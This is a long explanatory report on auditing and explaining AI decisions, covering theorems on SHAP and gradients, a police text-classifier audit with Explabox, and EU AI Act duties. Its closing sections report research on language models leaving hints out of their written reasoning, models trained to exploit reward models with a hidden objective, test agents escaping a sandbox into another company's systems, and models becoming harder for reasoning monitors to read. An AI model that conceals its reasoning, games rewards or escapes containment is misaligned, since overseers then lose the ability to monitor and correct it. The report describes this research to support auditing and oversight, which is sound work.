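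If the auditor knows that the model is a straight line, the value and the slope determine it completely. If the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere, the explanation is uninformative. The proof goes like this:

1. Pick $n$ other applicants at random and label each by a coin toss. The chance that one of them uses exactly 60% is zero, so there is a small gap around 60% that contains none of them.
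2. Take any curve $g$ that passes through −0.2 at 60%, including one that matches the labels as well as possible. Its slope at 60% may contradict the explanation.
3. In the middle half of the gap, replace $g$ with the actual model, which has the right value and the right slope.
4. Join the pieces smoothly in the rest of the gap.

The repaired curve agrees with the explanation and gives all $n$ applicants the same outputs as before. Seeing the slope therefore rules out none of the patterns that the auditor could fit, so the complexity hasn't fallen.

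Limiting how steep the model can be does not solve the problem, because the slope could still change abruptly just beside the applicant. There must also be a limit, $\beta$, on how fast the slope changes. The value and slope at $x_0$ then restrict the output at a nearby point $y$:

$$\bigl|f(y) - f(x_0) - f'(x_0)(y-x_0)\bigr| \le \frac{\beta}{2}(y-x_0)^2$$

If the applicant reduces her card use to 50%, the slope predicts a score of −0.1. If $\beta$ is 2, the true score is within 0.01 of that. If $\beta$ is 200, the error could be as large as 1, which is half the scale. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is informative for any finite $\beta$, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. They acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation provides or say which values of $\beta$ would be good enough in practice.

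### SHAP, rules and counterfactuals

A model with ten features has only ten SHAP scores, but the calculation behind them involves 1,023 unknown averages of the model's outputs, one for every group of features except the complete set. Ten scores are too few to determine those averages, although averaging over many inputs makes SHAP look harder to defeat.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, the proof relies on the fact that an applicant's SHAP scores depend only on the model's overall average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. When features are continuous, randomly chosen applicants share no exact feature values with her. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a separate tiny region and give them any output without changing her SHAP scores.

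Günther and colleagues also cover anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above $40,000 and no missed payments", together with the share of matching inputs that get the same decision. If that share is 95%, a deep tree can still give any new applicants who match the rule a different decision, by making them tiny exceptions. This can't happen if the rule has no exceptions.

A similar distinction applies to counterfactual explanations. Most software returns a nearby input that gets a different decision. A stronger version would also guarantee that no closer input does, so the recipient would know the decision for a whole region around their case. Software that only searches locally can't guarantee this.

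| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient also has |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on depth |
| Ordinary counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on depth, or a limit on slope and the new score |

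The limit on depth may not help much in practice. For SHAP on a tree with $K$ levels, the proof compares the two sets on at least $2^K$ random inputs, or 64 for six levels and more than a billion for thirty. A model that adds up hundreds of shallow trees, as XGBoost does, is equivalent to one very deep tree.

This definition of information is so strict that SHAP can fail to meet it even for additive models, such as scorecards, where it recovers each factor's contribution exactly. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for these models if a factor's points can change by any amount between nearby values. For example, SHAP might correctly show that using 60% of her card limits lowered the applicant's score by 20 points, without showing how using 59% would have affected it.

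An uninformative explanation can therefore still be correct. A US refusal letter must state what counted against the applicant, and a correct SHAP score for an additive model shows this. She needs information about other inputs only when deciding what to do next, such as whether to pay down her credit cards.

Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation need only concern one decision. They reply that nobody can judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation on its own, and that the methods use the model's behaviour on other inputs anyway. This is a good answer to someone who wants to generalise from an explanation or act on it, but it is less convincing for a refusal letter, which only has to explain one decision.

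### Guessing which way a feature works

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients may do no better than guessing, concerns a narrower task. A user sees the attribution scores for one case and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near that case, such as "raising income raises the output" and "raising income lowers it". Sensitivity and specificity are the user's worst-case chances of being right when one or the other description is true. For sufficiently flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

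$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A user who tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 without looking at the scores.

The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so if the model has only one feature, that feature's score equals the difference. A score of 0.2 means that the output is 0.2 above average, but it doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. With several features, the proof keeps the model's behaviour fixed in a region around the case and changes it elsewhere until the scores take any chosen value. This requires some baseline cases outside that region.

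Both theorems are right about gradients, but they answer different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. Günther and colleagues call the same gradient uninformative, because "small enough" may mean a region that contains practically no other applicants. An auditor has to decide which of the two questions matters.

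*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) compares its own impossibility result with that of Bilodeau and colleagues and argues that attribution can fail not only on complex functions but also on extremely simple ones, if they contain a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features, which resembles the lenders' practice of swapping balance, limit and utilisation together.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, because a worst-case theorem might not matter for the networks people train in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they checked whether the scores showed which direction of change raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Raw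 gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

These results seem to conflict with the FinRegLab study of credit models, in which SHAP identified influential features far better than LIME did. The conflict may arise partly because SHAP compares a case with others that can be very different from it. Such comparisons are better suited to explaining why an applicant differs from accepted ones than to predicting what a small change would do.

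### What an auditor can still learn

Günther and colleagues' conclusion is sound for someone who receives an explanation with no guarantee that the model is simple. But ordinary test results fail the same standard. If the model could be any differentiable function, knowing its decisions for a million applicants doesn't reduce the complexity either, because the function can still vary arbitrarily between them. Without some assumption about the model, no finite list of individual facts determines the model's decision for the next applicant.

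Auditors avoid this problem by estimating how often an input changes decisions instead of explaining individual ones. Suppose an auditor suspects that a hiring model uses applicants' sex, and changes that entry in 1,000 randomly chosen applications. If no decision changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the edit would change the decision on fewer than about 0.3% of such applications. This conclusion doesn't depend on the model's complexity or on any theory about its slopes, but the test wouldn't detect a model that infers sex from other entries.

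Repeated queries can also answer questions about one person if the auditor knows a limit on the model's slope. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying random changes to the features and watching for a change in the output. Suppose the output can't change by more than the input does, and the auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. According to their formula, five queries detect such a feature with a probability of

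$$1-(1-0.4)^5 \approx 0.92$$

and the test never accuses a feature that has no effect. For ten pixels that may matter only in combination, the same test needs roughly 20,000 queries. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for a few suspects but not for a whole X-ray.

For an engineer who has the model file, the set of possible models contains only one, so no explanation can be informative under the definition. Yet the COVID-19 researchers got the idea of moving the shoulders from heat maps. The definition assumes a recipient who can work out every consequence of what she already knows, which nobody can do with a deep network. A developer can use an explanation to choose which experiment to run, so Günther and colleagues seem to go too far when they say that their results also apply to developers who debug their own models.

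An outside auditor may face a provider who wants to hide something. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes a legal, philosophical and technical case against relying on post-hoc explanations when the two sides have opposing interests. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors, or groups of users, who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check them for consistency. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes.

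Günther and colleagues add that a collection of explanations is uninformative if each explanation is uninformative on its own. With gradients, for example, one can adjust the curve separately around each applicant. A consistency check can still catch a false explanation. If a bank falsely says that a balance of $14,000 would have led to approval, one query with that balance can refute it.

The paper's legal conclusion also goes beyond what its mathematics proves. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under the EU's AI Act. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A correct account of one decision might satisfy that requirement even if the recipient can't use it to predict other decisions. The courts would have to decide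 whether such an account is "meaningful".

### Explanations with a stated range

The fullest published response, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), comes from largely the same researchers. It proposes that providers attach to each explanation a card stating where the explanation holds and how to read it.

The paper's example is a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that it would have approved her with a balance of $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that being two years older won't matter and that a balance above $14,000 can't hurt. An ordinary counterfactual explanation doesn't guarantee either assumption.

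A card would state such limits. The researchers wrote one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks, and states that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The researchers prove that a counterfactual with a guaranteed region like this is informative. The region could be too small to be useful, but the card shows the applicant how large it is.

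SHAP is harder to repair. In one heart disease example, the SHAP scores for age rose with age among similar patients, but raising the patient's age in the model's input lowered the predicted risk. The scores of other features had also changed. The card for SHAP therefore takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the SHAP plot as the effect of age only if the band between them is narrow.

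The proof that SHAP becomes informative requires the scores to be stable throughout a region, not just for the patients the provider tested. The provider can read the region's exact limits from the thresholds of a small decision tree. If a neural network's band is based on 50 patients, the model could behave differently for patients between them, so an auditor should ask how many inputs the provider tested and how it chose them. The researchers have not yet tested whether the cards stop people from misreading explanations.

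## Policing: generating an audit report for a text classifier

An audit report has to cover the whole model, including its data, its mistakes and how it behaves when the input changes, whereas an explanation card states the limits of one explanation. The Netherlands National Police built a free toolkit, Explabox, to produce such reports for models that classify or score text. Robeer, Bron and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explabox* that auditors otherwise have to combine separate programs for fairness, explanation and testing, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Readers of the reports range from developers to legal and ethical oversight bodies.

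The user supplies a data set and a model, and Explabox analyses them in four steps called explore, examine, explain and expose. The model can be any Python function that returns a prediction, so the tester doesn't need access to its internals.

Explabox's guide *Example Usage* demonstrates the steps on patients' reviews of drugs. This section uses an invented police classifier instead, because the consequences are easier to see. The classifier labels each crime report "urgent" or "routine", and officers deal with the urgent ones first. People type the reports into a web form, or call handlers write them down. The developers trained the classifier on 8,000 old reports and kept 2,000 for testing. The results below are also invented, but the functions are Explabox's.

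### Explore and examine

The explore step describes the data without running the model. It counts the texts with each label and gives the shortest, longest and average text length. The test set contains 200 urgent reports and 1,800 routine ones.

These counts can't show whether the labels are right. The drug guide describes ratings of 1 to 5 as negative, 5 to 6 as neutral and 6 to 10 as positive, so 5 and 6 each have two possible labels. The counts would look normal however the developers had resolved the overlap, so an auditor also needs the labelling rule. For the police classifier, the auditor would want to know whether the person who labelled a report "urgent" already knew how the case had ended.

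The examine step runs the model on the test texts and compares its answers with the labels.

| | Model says urgent | Model says routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Routine | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |

The accuracy is 93.5%, but the model misses one urgent report in five. Another function lists all 130 mistakes in full, grouped by correct and predicted label. Someone who reads the 40 missed urgent reports might notice that nearly all came through the web form.

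### Explain

Explabox can explain the model's behaviour on a whole data set or on one text. For a data set, it can rank words by mutual information, which measures how much the presence of a word reveals about the label:

$$I = \sum_{w,\,y} p(w,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

Here $w$ is whether the word is present, $y$ is the label, and $p$ is the share of texts with that combination. Suppose the word "caller" appears in 100 of the 2,000 test reports. The model marks 90 of those urgent, and 160 of the other 1,900. The formula gives about 0.12 bits. The total uncertainty about the model's label is 0.54 bits, so the word accounts for almost a quarter of it.

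That is a reason for suspicion, but the model may not be using the word "caller". Call handlers write it, and people may be more likely to phone about urgent matters. According to the reference pages of the National Police Lab AI's *explabox*, the function ranks words by the model's labels unless the user switches to the human labels. An auditor who doesn't know the setting can't tell whether the list describes the model or the data.

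The toolkit can also pick out typical and unusual texts. By default, it measures similarity by the words in the texts, so the selection doesn't show which texts the model treats as similar.

For a single text, Explabox runs LIME unless the user chooses another method, such as SHAP or a small decision tree. For the report "Caller says her ex-husband is outside with a hammer", LIME might give "caller" a weight of 0.31, "hammer" 0.22 and "outside" 0.09.

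Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes LIME give the same weights on every run, so an auditor can reproduce the explanation exactly. But it also hides how much the weights vary with LIME's random sampling. With a different seed, "outside" might get a weight of −0.02, so it is worth running LIME with several seeds before relying on the smaller weights.

### Expose

In the expose step, Explabox changes the input and runs the model again. It offers three main kinds of test:

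- **Altered texts.** The software adds typos, switches to capitals or deletes characters throughout the test set, then compares performance before and after.
- **Random strings.** It feeds the model emojis, blank spaces or Cyrillic letters, and reports the percentage of inputs that the model handles without failing.
- **Templates.** The tester writes a sentence with gaps for names or cities. The software fills them in and checks whether the model returns the expected label every time.

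The user can also write a new alteration, and can settle the question about "caller" by deleting the word from every report and running the model again. If the model then catches only 110 of the 200 urgent reports instead of 160, it was relying on the word, as the newsgroup classifier relied on stray words from message headers. This would put a person who types a threat into the web form at a disadvantage, because they would never write "caller". Explabox therefore lets users check an explanation, but they can file the LIME chart without doing so.

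Template test results depend on which label the tester expects. One template in the guide produces the text "My friend JAMES dislikes this medicine. It is not terrible!", and the expected label is negative. A sensible reader might call that text neutral, but a model that did so would fail the test.

A test's name can also be misleading. In one exercise in the guide, users are meant to test whether random typos make the model worse, but the suggested code adds two exclamation marks to each review. A report headed "typo test" would be wrong, and a reader would notice only by reading the code.

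The report should also give the sample size behind the success rate. The reference pages give an example with 50 generated sentences. If the model passes all 50, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, and that figure applies only to sentences from the same template.

### What makes the report auditable

An auditor who receives this report a year later has to be able to confirm it. That takes more than the results:

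| Property | What goes wrong without it | What Explabox provides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model and data versions | The auditor reruns the test on a retrained model and can't explain the different result | Descriptive information about the model and data |
| Rerunnable tests | The auditor can't repeat a random sample or a LIME explanation | Control of seeds, and a record of the data subset and settings for each test |
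| Protected log | A developer runs a test five times and files the best result | Files that the user has to protect |
| Named approver | Nobody is answerable for accepting the 40 missed reports | No field for it in the documented report items |
| Set format | Readers don't notice a missing test | Standard layouts for each result, but the user chooses which tests to run |

Explabox's main strength is that users can rerun its analyses. Robeer and colleagues say the toolkit provides full traceability, and according to its documentation, each result has a field for the settings that produced it. One small gap is that the function that samples texts uses a new seed each time unless the user sets one, whereas most of the other random functions start from seed 0.

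Version tracking is weaker. The documented fields for a performance result hold the labels, metrics, type of result and settings, but not a model version. *The Explabox* (2024), an earlier paper on the toolkit, listed better tracking of where data and models come from as future work. The police can track versions themselves by storing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act's logging rules, similarly recommends a unique identifier for each data set and each training run.

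Hashes can protect the log too. If every entry includes the hash of the one before it, removing or editing an old entry breaks the chain unless every later entry is also rewritten. To detect such a rewrite, the police would need to keep a copy of the latest hash where the developers can't change it.

Explabox's *Overview* lists the output formats, which include web pages and structured data files. These formats help readers but don't make a report complete. If a developer skips a test, a QMRF (the form for models that predict toxicity) shows a blank where the result would go, but an Explabox report does not.

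An audit report with all five properties would show that a named person tested a particular version of the classifier on particular data and found that it missed 40 of 200 urgent reports. It wouldn't show that these were the right tests. If the template test fills in first names from a list with few Turkish or Moroccan ones, the model could pass every time and still treat reports that mention such names differently. The audit report can also prove that LIME produced a certain chart, but not that the chart reflects how the model works.

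### Four duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including setting priorities for sending out police and other emergency services. The invented classifier would probably fall under that use. The Commission's guidance on classifying systems was still a draft in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

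| Article | Who owes what | What the audit report contributes | Date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, with Annex IV | The provider prepares technical documentation for the authorities | Test results and known weaknesses | 2 December 2027 |
| 12 | The provider builds the system so that it can log events automatically | Nothing directly, since it covers tests and not daily use | 2 December 2027 |
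| 13 | The provider gives the deployer the information needed to interpret the outputs | Accuracy figures and the conditions in which the model fails | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person it affects | Background on the model, but not an account of that decision | 2 August 2026 |

The technical documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. It also covers the algorithms and risk management, and the European Commission says providers should keep it up to date throughout the system's life. Annex IV includes test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, so an unsigned Explabox file would not be enough.

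The Act specifies what a log must contain for only one kind of system, software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. That log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires only that the log help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider of the urgency classifier could therefore argue that a time and a label are enough, but to reconstruct a decision, the police would also need the text of the report and the model version.

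Article 86 applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A victim whose report waited for two days could argue that it applies to them. The full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page allows EU or national law to make exceptions to the right to an explanation, which matters for the police. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent one.

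### The postponed dates and the missing standards

European technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into detailed specifications, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for amending the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, with the new timetable in Article 113.

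The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), which include the duties on documentation, logs and information for deployers. The new date is December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps its original date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions the amendment didn't postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026.

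It isn't yet clear how much practical effect the right to an explanation in Article 86 has. Article 6, which decides what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed articles. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were in service before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would exclude nearly every system now in use from Article 86. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a police classifier that went into service this year might have until then. A court could disagree, because lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 itself.

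The amendment also tells the Commission to request more standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product law together. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties apply, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which are part of the technical documentation. It must also design a simplified documentation form that small and medium-sized companies can use. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, but without a common layout, two providers can both comply and still produce reports that are hard to compare.

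### Scoring explanations across a whole system

Even a good audit report describes the model only at the time of testing. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes measuring every week how many of a system's decisions the company can explain. Staff draw a sample of 500 decisions and score the explanation of each one:

$$Q = 0.5\,EC + 0.3\,CMC + 0.2\,TS$$

$EC$ is the share of the variation in the prediction that the eight most important SHAP features cover. $CMC$ measures how closely SHAP and LIME agree on the order of the features, and $TS$ measures how similar the explanations of similar decisions remain from week to week. A decision with $EC$, $CMC$ and $TS$ values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 scores 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so the decision counts as unexplained. The system's "explainability debt score" is the share of sampled decisions that score below the threshold.

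None of the three ingredients measures faithfulness. If the police classifier relied almost entirely on the word "caller", its explanations could be concentrated, consistent across methods and stable over time, which would earn a high score. A better model that gave forty words equal weight would score lower on $EC$.

The evidence comes from one fraud detection system at an unnamed financial company. Pathak reports that the debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 in a year while accuracy stayed at 98.46%, and that a trend line had predicted the resulting audit failure six months ahead. The paper's own figures contradict its main claims:

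| Claim | What the other figures imply |
|---|---|
| The score rose by 0.008 a week | A rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks is about 0.0024 a week |
| The score crossed the limit of 0.25 in week 52 | It was 0.23 that week |
| Transactions above $10,000 accounted for 78% of the debt | They were 12% of transactions with a debt score of 0.62, which contributes 0.07, or about a third |

Accounting for the sampling method doesn't make the last claim correct. Pathak deliberately oversampled large transactions, so they made up about 47% of the sample. Using that share gives 0.29, which is higher than the whole system's score.

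The framework also includes a monthly check of whether experts find the explanations acceptable, but the paper doesn't report acceptance rates, which would have been useful evidence. It also gives August 2026 as the date Article 13 took effect, which is more than a year too early. The paper's suggestion that companies report on high-stakes decisions separately is still sensible, because an average across all decisions can hide a serious problem in a small group.

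In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) rate five explanation methods, rather than decisions, from 1 to 5 on qualities such as auditability. They combine the ratings into scores for compliance staff, users and developers. The ratings come from the research literature, with some adjustments, and not from tests on the bank fraud system in their example.

The choice of weights affects the result. SHAP gets 3.40 for compliance, which is "medium". That score is then multiplied by 1.15 because the bank's system blocks payments without prior human approval, which raises it to 3.91, or "high". A decision tree that imitates the model gets the top compliance score. Auditors can read the tree easily, but Rudin's objection applies, since the tree must differ from the model in some cases. Scores like these can help a team discuss what it needs, but they don't show that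 any explanation is correct.

### When another company has the records

Suppose one company publishes a general-purpose language model, a second adapts it to classify crime reports, and the police buy the classifier. A woman whose report it marked "routine" wants to know why no officer came.

| What she might need | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Her report, the label and what the officers did next | The police |
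| The version that ran that day, its test results and its known weaknesses | The company that built the classifier |
| The data behind the original language model | The company that published it |

Article 86 makes the police responsible for the explanation. They can tell her that the system marked her report as routine and that an officer accepted the label, but they may not be able to say what in her report led to that label. The second company can't find out either if it has replaced the model without keeping the old version. The Austrian phone contract case was similar, because the phone operator refused the customer but the credit agency had the calculation.

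The amended Article 25 deals with part of this. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. When a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, disclose known limitations and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. The amendment adds fines for companies that break these rules.

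These duties help the companies that build the system, but not the police who use it. Article 25 has also been postponed, so the right to an explanation formally took effect 16 months before the duty to share the records behind it. The woman cannot obtain documentation herself under Article 77, but public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain it through the authority that supervises the AI market, which can request it from the provider.

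The police can do some of the auditing themselves. Explabox is meant for purchased models as well as in-house ones, and most of its tests need only labelled texts and the ability to run the model. Without the training data, the police could still discover the model's reliance on "caller", but they couldn't trace where it came from. To answer a question about a past decision, they would need the version of the model that made it. Their contract should therefore require the supplier to return a version number with every label and to keep each version working for as long as people can challenge the decisions.

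## Language models: explanations in words and from inside the network

If the police classifier were a chatbot, an officer could ask it why it marked a report "routine" and get a fluent answer that might not be true. Draft Annex 22 excludes generative AI from critical uses, and the new US bank guidance doesn't cover it, so most of the evidence about such answers comes from the companies that build the models.

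A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network processes all the text so far, including what it has already written. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text becomes part of the input for the answer, so changing it can change the answer.

A language model performs billions of calculations for every token, and few of them leave any trace in the text. Its written reasoning is an output, just as its answer is, and the model can respond to something in its prompt without mentioning it. If a user asks for an explanation after the answer, that explanation can't have influenced the answer.

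### Hints that models don't mention

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured how often written reasoning leaves out something that mattered. The experiment, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), worked like this:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one option. In some prompts a professor suggested the answer, and in others it appeared in the question's metadata.
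3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Since only the hint had changed, a switch to the hinted option is good evidence that the hint caused the switch. The researchers also corrected for switches that happen by chance. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the other three-quarters of Claude's cases, someone who read its reasoning would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

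In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The experiment behind the first result didn't test whether models intend to conceal their reasoning. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI, suggests such an intention when it takes the result to mean that models can "hide" their true reasoning. A model can also easily use a hint without any reasoning. On a task with many steps, it usually has to write down more of its work, which makes the text more useful to a monitor.

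In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

The models in the 2025 experiment are long out of date, and newer ones may be harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore now do more of its reasoning without showing it in the text, though neither finding gives a new rate to compare with the 25%.

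### Tracing a sum through the network

Attribution graphs are meant to trace the computation inside a language model. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Anthropic's researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the original using millions of features. These are patterns of activity inside the network, unlike the input features that SHAP scores. Ideally, each responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6.

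To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers:

1. record which internal features are active;
2. compute how much each one contributes to later features and to the output;
3. remove the weakest links and group similar features together;
4. suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

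$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection for this prompt. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.4 contributes 0.8. The contributions add up because the researchers hold fixed the network's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier words it draws on. The graph therefore can't explain why the network drew on those words.

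*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 and 9. If the rough estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, the sum must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right result, so a reviewer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. But the traced computation didn't carry a 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to do addition separately.

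The answer was correct and the stated method was mathematically valid, so this mismatch did no harm. A mismatch matters more when people trust the answer because of the stated method, as they might if a model's output described checking a drug impurity against each exception to an alert.

The graph is also an estimate, and the researchers say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even those graphs capture only part of the computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. In a companion paper on a smaller network, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers add an "error" term to each graph to make up the difference, but this term doesn't explain what the replacement model missed.

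A bank that had to explain every refused loan couldn't rely on a method that works for one case in four. It could still use the method to investigate a few puzzling cases, if it had access to the model's internals.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that a model's original neurons may be easier to understand than researchers had assumed. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* describes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Some people compared this with an earlier figure of 1.7%, but Mowshowitz says the two figures measure different things. Knowing what each neuron does wouldn't be enough to explain an answer that depends on thousands of them together.

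### Turning internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, take a more direct approach by training one language model, the verbaliser, to describe the network's state in words. At a given layer, the state at each token is a long list of numbers, called an activation. A second model, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. This works like the autoencoder that rebuilds photographs of vials, except that the compressed version is a few paragraphs of text.

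If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

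A high score means the description carries a lot of information about the activation, but that information needn't be in the plain meaning of the words. Two models rewarded only for reconstruction could in principle learn a private code. The initial training on summaries, along with a penalty for drifting from it, keeps the text readable.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. For example, the description of a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

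Nobody has a correct description to compare with, so the researchers checked the tool in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The tool's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activity. The model then stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, but it shows that the description captured something that influenced the next line.

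An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then checked the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions gave them a hypothesis to confirm in the data, much as heat maps did in the COVID-19 study.

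When the tool reports that a model suspects it is being tested, but the model hasn't written so, the report is harder to check. The researchers compared situations in which suspicion should be more or less likely. The tool reported suspicion more often on test conversations than on real ones, and less often after the researchers rewrote a test to look more realistic. These results support using the tool to compare groups of conversations, but they don't establish that any single report of suspicion is correct.

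### Looking for a planted trait

The benchmarks for colouring atoms used networks whose rule the researchers already knew. The nearest equivalent for language models is to train a model to have a bad trait and ask auditors to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

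Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. Those three searched the training data, wrote prompts intended to provoke odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits a network's activity into separate features. The fourth team did not find the objective. It could only send the model prompts and read its replies, as an ordinary customer would.

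All three successful teams could search the training data as well as use interpretability tools, so the Longterm Wiki overstates the tools' role when it credits them with the successes. Once a team suspected something about reward models, it could look up the training documents that had produced the trait. In a follow-up comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders again worked well, as did prefilling. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue, which requires no access to the network's internals.

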